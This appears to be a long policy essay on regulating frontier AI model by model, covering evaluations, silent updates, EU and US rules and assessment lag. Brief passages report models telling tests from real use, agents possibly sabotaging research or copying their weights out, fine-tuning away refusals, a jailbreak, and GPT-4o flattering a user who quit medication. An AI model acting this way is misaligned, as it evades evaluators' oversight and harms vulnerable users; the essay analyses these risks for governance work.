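# Regulating AI model by model when new models arrive faster than they can be assessed

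## What it means to regulate AI one model at a time

Many of the rules that governments and companies have written for advanced AI apply to one model at a time. When a model meets some condition, evaluators test it, and the result determines what its developer must do or may do next. In this model-by-model regulation, findings about a particular model trigger its developer's duties, and the developer uses such findings to meet them. Regulators treat drugs and aircraft in much the same way, and the method suits products that stay the same for years. People disagree about whether it suits AI models, which developers revise and replace far more often.

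### General-purpose models and how developers make them

An AI model is a program that gets its behavior from training on data instead of from rules a programmer wrote. Until a few years ago, regulators dealt mostly with task-specific models, which predict one kind of outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, such as summarizing a contract, writing software, drawing a picture or operating a computer for someone. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the rules discussed below mainly concern them.

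Developers build such a model in stages, as described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer runs a huge amount of text, images or other material through a neural network, a layered web of simple processing units. A language model, for example, tries to predict the next word, and when it is wrong, the training software adjusts the strengths of the connections between units (the weights). This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The result is a base model, which contains a broad range of information but which the developer has yet to shape into a product.

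In post-training, the developer shapes the base model. It may train the model further on selected examples, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs the developer wants and penalizes the others. According to Kaplan (2026), chief science officer at Anthropic, a leading developer, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reinforcement learning teaches models to solve science problems and write code as well as to be helpful and harmless.

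Developers alternate post-training with tests until the model meets their specifications. Then they build it into a system that includes a chat window, filters and scaffolding (software around a model that gives it tools, memory or other models to work with). ChatGPT is a system, and GPT-5 is one of the models that has run inside it. After release, developers continue to fine-tune the model and change the software around it, so the same model name can later refer to something different from what evaluators tested.

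### Evaluations and the people who run them

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Benchmarks, the most common kind, are fixed sets of tasks with scored answers. In red-teaming, people or automated systems act as adversaries and try to make the model misbehave. Other evaluations test for one specific danger. A technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices simulate the core steps of a biological attack with and without access to the model, so that evaluators can measure how much the model raises their success rate. Evaluators test for cyberattack capabilities with "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks for the model to break into. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Anthropic's Mythos Preview ten attempts at a range with 32 steps. According to *How good is Mythos?*, a commentator's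 newsletter, it was the first model to complete all the steps in at least one attempt.

General-purpose models are harder to test than older models built for a single task. With a model that predicts loan defaults, an evaluator can hold back some cases whose outcomes are known and count how many the model gets right. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) note in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that such a test has an obvious target, a bounded set of uses to cover, and a result that others can reproduce. Tests of general-purpose models have none of these advantages. Evaluators have to test general abilities and hope that they bear on what people will later do with the model, and Wang and colleagues think the connection is often tenuous. Bengio and colleagues also report that models distinguish tests from real use more often than they did a year earlier, so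 a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

The companies that make the models do much of the testing themselves, as Business Standard reported in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (2026). Google DeepMind uses automated tests and specialist red teams, and OpenAI combines automated tests with expert review. Governments have begun to test models too. Besides the British institute, New York now has a state-run program, which Governor Kathy Hochul launched in November 2026 with more than 80 scientists. Its researchers can study only what the companies disclose publicly, as Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* (2026) noted. Nonprofits do the rest of the testing. The best known, METR, has tested many individual models and in the fall of 2026 also assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic.

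### From trigger to decision

Model-by-model regulation attaches consequences to these tests in four steps. A model meets a trigger, evaluators test it, somebody records a finding, and a duty or decision follows.

The trigger for an assessment can be an event, such as a release, or a property of the model, such as the amount of computation used to train it. One developer's safety framework, which appears in part in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), uses an event. The developer conducts a risk assessment when it first deploys a new frontier model outside the company, and another for a later version if that version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. It checks whether a version meets either condition by running evaluations that include its automated benchmarks. The decision to conduct another assessment therefore also depends on testing,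 and a weak benchmark could keep the fuller assessment from starting.

Evaluators usually look for capabilities chosen in advance. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers' frameworks list capabilities that would pose intolerable risks without adequate safeguards, such as the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The finding is then a judgment about whether the model has such a capability, or whether the tests can rule it out. All four steps took place in 2025, when several companies tested new models before release, could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, and released them with additional safeguards.

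Those arrangements were mostly voluntary, but legislators have started to write similar ones into law. Under the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model "with systemic risk" has to notify the European Commission, assess and mitigate the model's risks, and report incidents, according to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a stricter scheme called release gate regulation. A regulator would decide whether to authorize deployment based on independent tests, and could require the developer to do more testing, add safeguards or train the model further.

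Governments can also act against a single model without such a statute. In June 2026 Anthropic had to cut off access to its newest models because the US Commerce Department applied export controls to them. White House officials also reportedly urged OpenAI to give its upcoming model only a limited release. Informal talks brought both interventions to an end within weeks, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026), which cites legal scholars who consider this sort of presidential regulation less transparent and less stable than legislation.

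Two other designs regulate the uses of AI or its developers instead of individual models. Under rules on uses, such as the "high-risk" duties in the EU's AI Act, credit scoring and the screening of job applicants are covered whichever model is used. Legislators have postponed those duties to December 2027 and in some cases August 2028, according to TechRadar's *Regulated industries are already ahead of the AI Act* (2026). Rules on developers, also called entity-based regulation, apply to the company. New York's RAISE Act, for example, requires large developers to register with the state, publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

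Wang and colleagues favor rules on uses because the many uses of a general-purpose model have little in common except the model's technical properties, such as its size, which are easy to measure but poor proxies for harm. The objection that new models arrive faster than they can be assessed is separate, and would apply even if the model were the right thing to assess for risk.

### Law that trails technology

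The EU began regulating general-purpose models late and in a hurry. Emborg (2023), in *The EU's Pacing Problem*, recalls that the Commission's 2021 draft did not define general-purpose AI and dealt only with systems designed for specific purposes. After ChatGPT appeared, policymakers had to add another layer of rules to a law whose logic was already settled. Schrepel (2025), in *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act*, concludes that technology can break the structure of any regulation, however broad.

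Emborg's title borrows a phrase from Gary Marchant, an American legal scholar. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), Marchant argued that technologies were developing ever faster while the law was, if anything, slowing down, with legislatures gridlocked and regulation ossified. He expected this to leave some problems with obsolete rules and others with no meaningful oversight. In one of his examples, the US Congress tied a set of pollution requirements to the ozone standard without allowing for changes in that standard, even though the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to upgrade it periodically. Any upgrade would make it absurd to enforce the requirements as written. Andrew Askland retells the case in his introduction to *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), which Marchant edited with Braden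 Allenby and Joseph Herkert. Askland remarks that regulations often address a "snapshot" of a technology that is already changing.

Marchant proposed sunset clauses and mandatory periodic reviews, among other measures. Legislators have written review clauses into laws. Schrepel (2025), in *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, scored eight recent EU digital laws, including the AI Act, against fourteen criteria of adaptability. He found many review clauses, often with several years between reviews, but only the Commission can start a revision of any of the eight laws, and most of them do not require it to.

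In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described an older, related problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life it is easy to change course, but nobody knows enough about the harms to justify doing so. Later the harms are plain, but by then "control has become costly and slow", a phrase Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). The essay *The pacing problem, the Collingridge dilemma, technological determinism* (2018) treats the dilemma as, in a sense, a restatement of the pacing problem. I would keep the two separate because they need different remedies.

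A faster legislature would ease Marchant's problem but do little for Collingridge's, which comes from a lack of knowledge early on. Collingridge's remedy was to favor decisions that people can correct later and to keep several technical options open.

History is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of either idea. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, lists civil aviation and even nuclear power among the successes of risk management. Such industries succeed partly because their systems are stable or standardized, so engineers can learn from accumulated experience how they fail. The article lists technologies with diffuse, expansive and weakly defined capabilities among the hard cases, and general-purpose models fit that description fairly well.

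Model-by-model regulation has a narrower problem than the one Marchant worried about, because the test of each product lags as well as the statute. Even if a legislature wrote a perfect AI statute and amended it every month, evaluators would still need time to test each model, and their finding would still concern only the model they tested. An aviation authority can rely on its approval of an airliner for as long as airlines fly that design, whereas a finding about a frontier model may describe something that the developer has since altered or withdrawn. Even developers' accounts of their own models go out of date in this way. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 covered events up to July 15, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that a delay of that length would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed like quite a while.

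Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Those who act early may adopt measures that fail or do harm, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. They write that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years. They add that developers keep some information private, including what data they trained on and what safety problems they encountered during development. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) similarly argues that capabilities are growing rapidly but the capacity to test them is not. Taylor set up the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and now runs an AI company.

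### The argument in numbered form

Applied to model-by-model regulation, the worry becomes an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. The rule acts on findings about a particular model.
2. Those findings arrive after the developer has changed or replaced that model.
3. The findings reveal little about the model's successor.
4. The regulator cannot fill the gap by prediction, because it does not know how developers are producing new capabilities.
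5. Therefore the rule describes capabilities that are no longer the most advanced.

Findings about a model would do little harm if they were late but still applied to the next model, or if they soon expired but arrived at once. Even if they were both late and short-lived, a regulator might still forecast the next model if it knew how the developer was building it, but that knowledge is scarce. Anthropic concedes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) that the world cannot see what goes on inside AI labs, and for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The following sections test each premise in turn against the evidence.

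## What counts as one model, and when a change makes a new one

The argument's first premise depends on a name like GPT-5 referring to something definite, but developers keep changing what the name covers after release. They can change the weights, the filters, the tools, the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message) and the software that routes each request to a particular version. Whether an earlier finding still holds depends on which part they changed and what the finding was about.

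### Updates under an unchanged name

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has sold access to a model called deepseek-chat since May 2024. Over nineteen months, it made ten documented releases under that name, according to *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026). DeepSeek recorded the changes in its release notes, so customers who read them could follow what changed. *Silent Updates* defines a silent update as an undisclosed change that materially affects what users see.

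A study of nine companies that sell access to their own models found that seven publish quantitative safety results, but none gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model customers reach is the one in the published tests. OpenAI's report on GPT-5, for example, gives scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Customers' software requests dated versions such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and OpenAI does not specify in the report which of them produced the scores. Only Anthropic names the fixed version it tested, but some of its dangerous-capability scores are the highest results from several internal versions.

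One person did the scoring, and the scores measure what the companies disclose, not how well they keep track internally. A regulator with a right to see a developer's records might make the connection that an academic cannot. The connection is also technically feasible. Replicate, a company that hosts models, labels each deployment with a content hash, a fingerprint computed from its files. An evaluator who records the hash can check later whether the files have changed.

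The best measurement of how often silent changes happen comes from *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), which monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses to which customers' software sends its requests. Every hour for more than four months, the study sent each endpoint the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities that the model gave to possible first words of a reply. It found 37 suspected changes, slightly under one per endpoint per year. None occurred at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, and 34 of the 37 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and host. The method cannot distinguish a retrained model from new server software, so this is weak evidence that frontier developers quietly retrain the models they sell.

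The research suggests that outsiders can monitor models cheaply. Hourly checks of one endpoint cost about 14 cents a year at the prices the researchers used, and a later method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) needs only the model's ordinary output. These checks can show a regulator that something changed, but someone still has to find out whether the change matters.

*Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, an article by the policy organization The Future Society, examines 143 updates announced in the changelogs of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI from October 2023 to January 2025. That is about nine a month, in a period when the leading companies released only a handful of new foundation models a year. The Future Society judged that 61.1% of the updates could increase systemic risk (the EU's term for large-scale harm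 from the most capable models), while 4.8% focused on safety and security. The OECD hosts the article but does not endorse it.

The 61.1% figure is generous because it includes updates that only extended a model's reach. In the analysts' benchmark comparison, which is more informative, updated models were on average 10.2% more accurate on graduate-level questions than at their first release, and 32.3% more accurate on mathematical reasoning. An assessment that put an upper limit on a model's mathematical ability at release could therefore have become outdated without any new model appearing. According to the article, updates mostly go without comprehensive assessment, but it gives no count of the ones that companies did assess.

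An update can make an assessment's finding invalid without changing the model's abilities. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had made it flatter users. When one user said they had stopped taking their medication and had a spiritual awakening, the model replied that it was proud of them. An earlier finding that GPT-4o could not help a novice build a weapon probably still held after the update, but one about how it treated vulnerable users did not.

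### Fine-tuned and distilled models

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, usually on a narrow set of examples. If evaluators found that the original lacked some dangerous ability, light fine-tuning on, say, insurance documents is unlikely to supply it. Fine-tuning can more easily invalidate findings about safeguards. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), whose safety chapter sets out how providers of the most capable general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act, lists vulnerability to the removal of guardrails as a source of systemic risk. Training away a model's refusals gives users access to existing abilities that the evaluators already knew about. The developer may have judged those abilities acceptable only because the model refused to use them.

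In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student is physically a new object, with its own weights and often its own design, but much of its skill comes from the teacher. If the teacher could not do something dangerous, a student that learned only from it probably cannot either. When the teacher does have a dangerous ability, only testing the student will show how much of that ability it kept. Whether the student refuses the same requests as the teacher also needs separate testing, because that depends on which outputs its trainers chose to collect.

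For such cases, the Code lets a provider treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has gone through a full assessment, if three conditions hold. The provider must foresee no materially different way for the harm to come about. The new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant light benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. And the provider must know of no difference in design or safeguards that would materially raise the risk. If the model qualifies, the provider is exempt from several duties, including giving outside evaluators free access after release.

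Much then depends on the light benchmarks. The provider must also know the reference model thoroughly. A company that distills a rival's model from its public outputs normally would not, so it could not rely on the rival's assessment.

### Who made the change

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), whether a changed model counts as new depends on who changed it. A model's lifecycle begins when its large pre-training run starts. Anything the same provider does to the model afterwards, before or after putting it on the market, is part of that lifecycle and does not create a new model. The Commission chose this broad reading because developers distill models, compress them and merge their weights, which leaves no clear boundary between one model and the next.

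A provider could therefore spend a year on reinforcement learning and double its model's scores, and the Commission would still treat it as the same model. But the provider has to keep the model's documentation up to date throughout the lifecycle. If the model carries systemic risk, the provider also has to assess that risk continuously, and more thoroughly at regular intervals and before key decisions.

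When a different company modifies the model, the Commission treats that company as the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The threshold is relative because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model, so modifiers of large models would reach a fixed threshold sooner. A modifier that cannot learn or estimate the original model's training compute instead uses a third of a fixed amount, which is currently 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk.

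The Commission concedes that few modifications may reach this level at present, and its *General FAQ* describes those that do as exceptional. The indicator also fits the principle behind it poorly. A company that trains a model to stop refusing requests may greatly change the model's systemic risk while using a tiny fraction of the original compute. The guidelines leave room to cover such cases, since they call for case-by-case assessment and do not bind the courts, but a company that relied on the one-third figure would conclude that it had no obligations.

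California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered a fine-tuned version of an already covered model in its own right if the fine-tuning used at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*. The European and Californian compute thresholds are nearly the same for an original model trained with 10^26 operations, but for one trained with 10^27, the European threshold is about eleven times the Californian one. The Californian definition also had no exception for the original developer, so a long enough round of its own post-training would have produced a new covered model.

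### The same weights with more ability

A developer can also improve the scaffolding around a model without changing its weights. It can give the model a web browser, a place to run programs and a store of notes, or allow it more test-time compute, the computation used while working on a task. Mistral made a similar change when it added web search to its chatbot, Le Chat.

Evaluators always test a model with particular tools and a particular computing budget, so their finding describes the combination. If users later get better tools, the finding may understate what they can do, even though the model's weights haven't changed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* makes the related point that safeguards may need to change as scaffolding improves, even if the model's own capabilities stay constant.

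The developer may not know what scaffolding exists, because other companies build much of it. The Code therefore requires a provider to document how its model fits into larger systems only as far as the provider knows.

The idea of one model is even harder to apply when models work in groups. Suppose somebody divides a task among twenty small models, so that one plans, others write the code and the rest look for mistakes. Even if evaluators have correctly found each model harmless, the group may be able to do something that none of its members could do alone. The Code lists a model's access to other models, its interactions with them and any tendency to collude as sources of systemic risk. But the Code's duties fall on providers of models with systemic risk, so if all twenty are too small to qualify, nobody has a duty to assess the group. The Commission can designate a smaller model as carrying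 systemic risk, but it designates models individually.

### When a provider has to renew its assessment

The guidelines determine which model a provider is responsible for. The Code also requires the provider to keep the assessment of that model current, and this duty depends much less on the model's identity. The Code's glossary allows for many versions of the same model, with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. In risk assessment, "model" generally means all the versions that together produce the risk, including the most advanced versions, those same versions with few or no safeguards, and versions in wide use.

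Before release, the provider gives the EU's AI Office a Model Report that explains why the model's risks are acceptable. It must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification has been materially undermined. The Code's examples include a material change in the model's capabilities through further post-training, additional tools or more test-time compute. They also include serious incidents, new uses of the model, and advances in testing that cast doubt on the original evaluations. The last example is unusual because it means a finding can become outdated even if the model has not changed.

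A provider that makes the change deliberately and plans to release it must first complete a full new assessment and the updated report. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed, the model counts as similarly safe or safer, or the provider will release a more capable model in less than a month. Between full assessments, the provider runs lighter, often automated tests at set points, which it can define by time, training compute or the number of people with access.

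### The dilemma of the "new model"

Any rule that attaches duties to new models must define "new", and the obvious definitions are either too broad or too narrow. If every change to weights, prompts, filters or tools makes a new model, developers must report trivial changes, and the regulator receives more reports than it can read. But if only a fresh pre-training run counts, a developer can substantially increase capabilities through post-training and scaffolding without triggering the duties.

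The Future Society proposes to avoid both failures by scaling oversight to the change. Updates that expand capabilities, add features or bring a model to a new platform would require a comprehensive risk assessment. Minor performance improvements and changes to developer tools would require a simplified assessment or none. Regulators would encourage safety improvements.

The proposal is sound in principle, but as drafted it puts too much in the top tier, which calls for comprehensive assessment. By the organization's own count, about 87 of the 143 updates increased risk, and it describes these in much the same terms as the updates that should trigger comprehensive assessment. If the two groups match, each of the five companies would have had to complete roughly one comprehensive assessment a month. One of the article's examples for this tier is the launch of Google's Gemini app on iPhones,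 which made the model available to more people but need not have changed it.

The EU's approach works better because the Code's test for renewing an assessment does not depend on whether the model is new. The weak point is the word "materially". The provider decides in the first instance whether a change was material, and outsiders often cannot see the change. Abraham and Bucknall complain that such terms rarely come with clear behavioral thresholds, and they propose three triggers in their place:

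- A jump beyond a set threshold on a suite of capability benchmarks, a significant change in how the model refuses a fixed set of requests, or a dangerous ability that was absent before would require a full re-evaluation.
- A shift beyond a set distance in the model's answers to a large, fixed collection of prompts would require updated documentation.
- A change to a component such as the system prompt, a filter or the routing software would require only a logged disclosure within a fixed period.

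They offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations, and they acknowledge that developers could tune models to the reference tests while behavior changes in ways the tests don't measure. Rotating the tests or keeping some private would help. Their arrangement makes a strict definition less burdensome, since a developer could log a small prompt change without reassessing the whole model.

Defenders of model-by-model regulation can also point out that regulators of other products have long faced this dilemma. Makers of aircraft and medical devices change their products too, and only substantial changes lead to reassessment. The Commission's guidelines draw on this tradition by quoting the Blue Guide, the EU's handbook on product rules, under which a product may count as new after "important changes or overhauls aiming to modify its original performance, purpose or type".

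I think this reply works for most of the cases above, with two adjustments. The Blue Guide refers to the aim of a change, and an engineer who alters a wing can usually predict the effect. But OpenAI did not intend GPT-4o to encourage people to stop taking their medicine. The threshold for AI models therefore has to depend on measured results as well as intentions, so some initial testing is needed to decide whether a change requires further tests.

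The other adjustment is to compare every version with the last one that evaluators fully assessed, instead of with its immediate predecessor. Otherwise, a developer could make twenty updates, each below the threshold, that add up to a large gain. The Code's wording suggests this approach, because the provider has to ask whether the justification in its existing report still stands.

### Models that keep learning

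The reply from product law is weaker for a model that learns while people use it. Most of today's models are released with fixed weights, which conversations with users do not change. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) describes some partial steps toward continual learning, such as products that store facts about a user between sessions. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, updates one of its models several times a day. But when Wilf-Townsend wrote in December 2025, no AI lab had released a general-purpose model that updated itself through everyday use, and he acknowledged that this might never happen.

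Such a model could acquire an ability it lacked at release, such as carrying out a cyberattack, or fall back into a bias or behavior that its developer had trained out. Both changes would matter to a regulator, but an audit before release would describe the model only as it started. In one of Wilf-Townsend's examples, a pharmaceutical company or university lab uses a model for its ordinary work, and that work slowly and inadvertently makes the model better at helping with biological weapons.

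How much of the EU's scheme would still work depends on where the learning takes place. Suppose the developer hosts one model that learns from all its users. The Commission considers control of the weights an important factor in deciding who has modified a model, so the developer would probably remain responsible for it. The duty to assess risk continuously would still make sense, but the duty to finish a new assessment before releasing a change would not, because the model would change while in use. Abraham and Bucknall's drift trigger could partly replace that second duty. The developer would give the model the same prompts every day and order a full evaluation once its answers differed enough from those of the assessed version. This would miss changes that didn't affect the answers to those prompts.

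Suppose each user has a separate copy that learns on the user's own computer. Under the guidelines, the user would presumably count as the modifier, but a single laboratory's daily work would hardly use a third of the compute that went into training a frontier model. There would therefore be no new provider, and the original developer might never see what the copy had become. Wilf-Townsend expects at least as many models as users in this case, and writes that this "could be the nail in the coffin of model-based approaches". A threshold of material change could still be defined, but nobody would be in a position to measure whether a copy had crossed it.

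Regulators could require continuous monitoring of the copies, but this would reduce users' privacy. They could also limit how developers allow their models to change, which would shift some of the regulation from models to firms. Wilf-Townsend warns that rules aimed at firms would also become less effective, because people who know far less about models than the developers do would make the important changes after release.

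## How long assessment takes and how quickly models are replaced

The argument's second premise, that findings arrive after the developer has changed or replaced the model, depends on two lengths of time. The assessment lag is the time from a model's first serious use until someone can act on an outside finding about it. The release interval is the time until the next model replaces it at the frontier. If evaluators need a month to assess a model that stays at the frontier for a year, the delay hardly matters.

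### The dates that make up the lag

An assessment can involve five dates: when the developer's staff first use the model internally, when the developer gives outside evaluators access, when it releases the model (sometimes to selected partners first), when the evaluators publish a finding or give it privately to a government, and when a regulator acts on that finding, for example by demanding safeguards or restricting sales. The order varies, since some evaluators get access only after release.

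Many developers' safety policies concentrate on testing before public release. METR's January 2025 essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that testing should start earlier. Testing before sale suits cars, toys and medical devices because they mainly endanger their users, but a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Thieves could steal its weights, or an employee could misuse it. A model working as an agent could also pursue goals its developer never intended, and sabotage research or copy its weights to outside computers. If staff have already used the model for months, a test completed the day before release is too late to prevent harm during that time.

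By METR's reasoning, the clock could start even before internal use. Withdrawing a model stops customers from misusing it, but its weights are worth stealing even if nobody uses them. Internal use is still the more practical starting point, because that is when the model begins to do work that can go wrong. METR asks developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest. It also wants them to keep testing before release, which it considers probably necessary but not sufficient.

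The right date to start measuring the lag depends on the harm a rule is meant to prevent. For fraud by customers, a regulator can count from release, since customers have no access before then. For theft or sabotage, the count has to start when the company begins using the model internally. Outsiders seldom learn that date, so most of the measurements below start later and understate the lag.

### What evaluators can do in the time they get

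The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, as appropriate for most model evaluations. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators often get much less. Outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and no more than that with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

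In one to three weeks, evaluators can run public benchmarks, try basic prompts and do some red-teaming. This usually reveals obvious vulnerabilities and gives a rough idea of what the model can do. Evaluators seldom have time to design new tests, adapt old ones, build scaffolding for the model or repeat a test that failed. Much of this skipped work is elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability. For example, if a model fails a hacking task because the evaluators' software cuts off long files, evaluators with one week may have to record a failure, while those with four weeks can fix the software and test the model again.

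When a regulator insists on a quick finding, the finding will often be less reliable. Evaluators who are rushed are more likely to miss a dangerous ability. They may also overestimate one, because they don't have time to repeat a surprising result.

Longer windows also have drawbacks. The developer has to assign staff to supervise the work and may have to postpone the release. Charnock and colleagues add that the developer may change the model substantially during the 20 days, leaving evaluators with a version too different from the one customers will use.

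The comparison assumes that the number of evaluators stays the same whatever the length of the window, so four weeks means four times as many hours of expert work as one week. It cannot show whether a team four times the size could do the same work in a week. Depth of access also matters, because evaluators who can fine-tune a model and inspect its internal workings may find abilities they would miss using prompts alone.

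### Thirty days at most in the United States

The US government chose nearly the same length of time as the EU, but as a maximum. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software vulnerabilities that the company offered it only to selected partners. Concern about the model led to an executive order on June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order tells federal agencies to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to "covered frontier models".

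The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, using a classified benchmark of advanced cyber capabilities. A model that was dangerous in biology but mediocre at hacking would apparently fall outside the framework.

The 30-day period was a compromise between the limit of up to 90 days in an earlier draft and the 14 days technology companies had pushed for, according to Geo News' *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reported that an early, unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory, but the signed order states that nothing in the relevant section authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. If government evaluators found on the 29th day that a model could shut down a power grid, the order would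 give them no authority to stop its release. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety advocacy group, welcomed the order but told reporters that the government needed a power to block unacceptably dangerous systems.

The order's window of up to 30 days comes before the developer releases the model to other trusted partners, which can be well before the public gets it. Developers can also ask the government whether a model still under development is likely to qualify, so contact can begin early. But the order sets no minimum, so as worded, a developer could offer three days and still take part.

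The order's history also suggests how long a general policy response takes. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, the president signed the order in June and officials finalized the framework in August. The White House had still not published it as of September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. But officials can act against a particular model without waiting for a new framework. They imposed the export controls of June 2026 after they discovered a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards.

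The government had been testing models long before the order. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 5, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Some were of advanced models that developers had not yet released. Developers frequently supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which lets evaluators see capabilities that a model's refusals would otherwise hide.

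CAISI signed its first agreements with developers in 2024, so its 40 evaluations average one or two a month, a respectable volume for a small public body. This count does not show that the lag is short, because it includes tests after release and NIST does not give the length of each evaluation or the date of each finding.

CAISI extended its early access to all the major American developers through new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and renegotiated ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. But the access is voluntary, and CAISI had no permanent legal standing when Tom's Hardware reported the agreements in May in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

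### A prompt finding and a refused test in Britain

The UK AI Security Institute's work on Mythos is the best evidence that assessment can be quick. The institute published findings on Mythos Preview in April 2026, the same month Anthropic announced it. In mid-May it reported on a newer version, according to Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The newer version completed one of the institute's two simulated networks in six of ten attempts and the other, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. The April findings were prompt, but a month later they understated what a model with the same name, Mythos Preview, could do.

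On September 1, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without first giving the institute access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time the institute had missed the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. The Financial Times, which first reported the story, said comparable American organizations did get access.

Anthropic has not publicly explained the decision. Minval Politika's Russian-language article *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели* reports that only vetted American organizations received the model at first. Anthropic declined to comment, but a week earlier it had said it was working with the US government to extend access quickly to more partners at home and abroad. Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to leave the institute out, though nobody has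 confirmed this. They also worried that the institute might lose access to the most advanced models in general.

On September 25, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the institute would not get to test new models from either developer. It was Anthropic's second refusal within a month. The problem had at first seemed confined to one company, because OpenAI had let the institute test its GPT-6 Astra model before release.

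If a developer excludes evaluators from a model that goes on general sale, they can still start testing it on release day as ordinary customers. They have to work with the safeguards switched on, and usage limits may prevent them from running enough tests for a reliable result. But Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1 to approved partners, so an excluded evaluator could not buy access, and there is no limit on how long its assessment could be delayed. CAISI may well have a finding about the same model, but a British regulator can use it only if the Americans share it.

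### The longer lag in published research

Officials who have no test results of their own may turn to published research, where the lag is much longer. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, collected 11,628 records from the medical database PubMed, dated January 2023 to June 2026. About half named a model whose age the researchers could calculate. For those records, the average time from the release of the newest model family named to the publication of the study grew from about four months at the start of the period to eighteen months at the end.

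Some of that growth is automatic, because a discontinued model gets three months older every quarter. If researchers had kept to the mix of model families they used in 2023, the average would have reached almost 33 months. They moved to newer models, but only fast enough to offset a little over half of that increase.

Randomized trials, the most rigorous studies in the collection, tested older models than any other experimental design. The median trial tested a model released 21 months before publication, compared with three months for the median preprint (a paper posted before peer review). Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to the choice of model rather than to how long trials take. Among studies of model families still in development, they found almost no difference in model age between trials and other designs. However, 62% of trials tested a discontinued family, against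 16% of preprints. They conclude that trial designers could correct the gap, for example by making the model a replaceable part of the trial.

That conclusion is less certain than it sounds because only 22 trials tested a model family still in development. The comparison may also hide the effect of slow trials, which it is supposed to rule out. If doctors start a trial with a current model and finish two years later, after the developer has abandoned that model family, the trial is counted among those that chose a discontinued model, even though the model was current when the doctors chose it.

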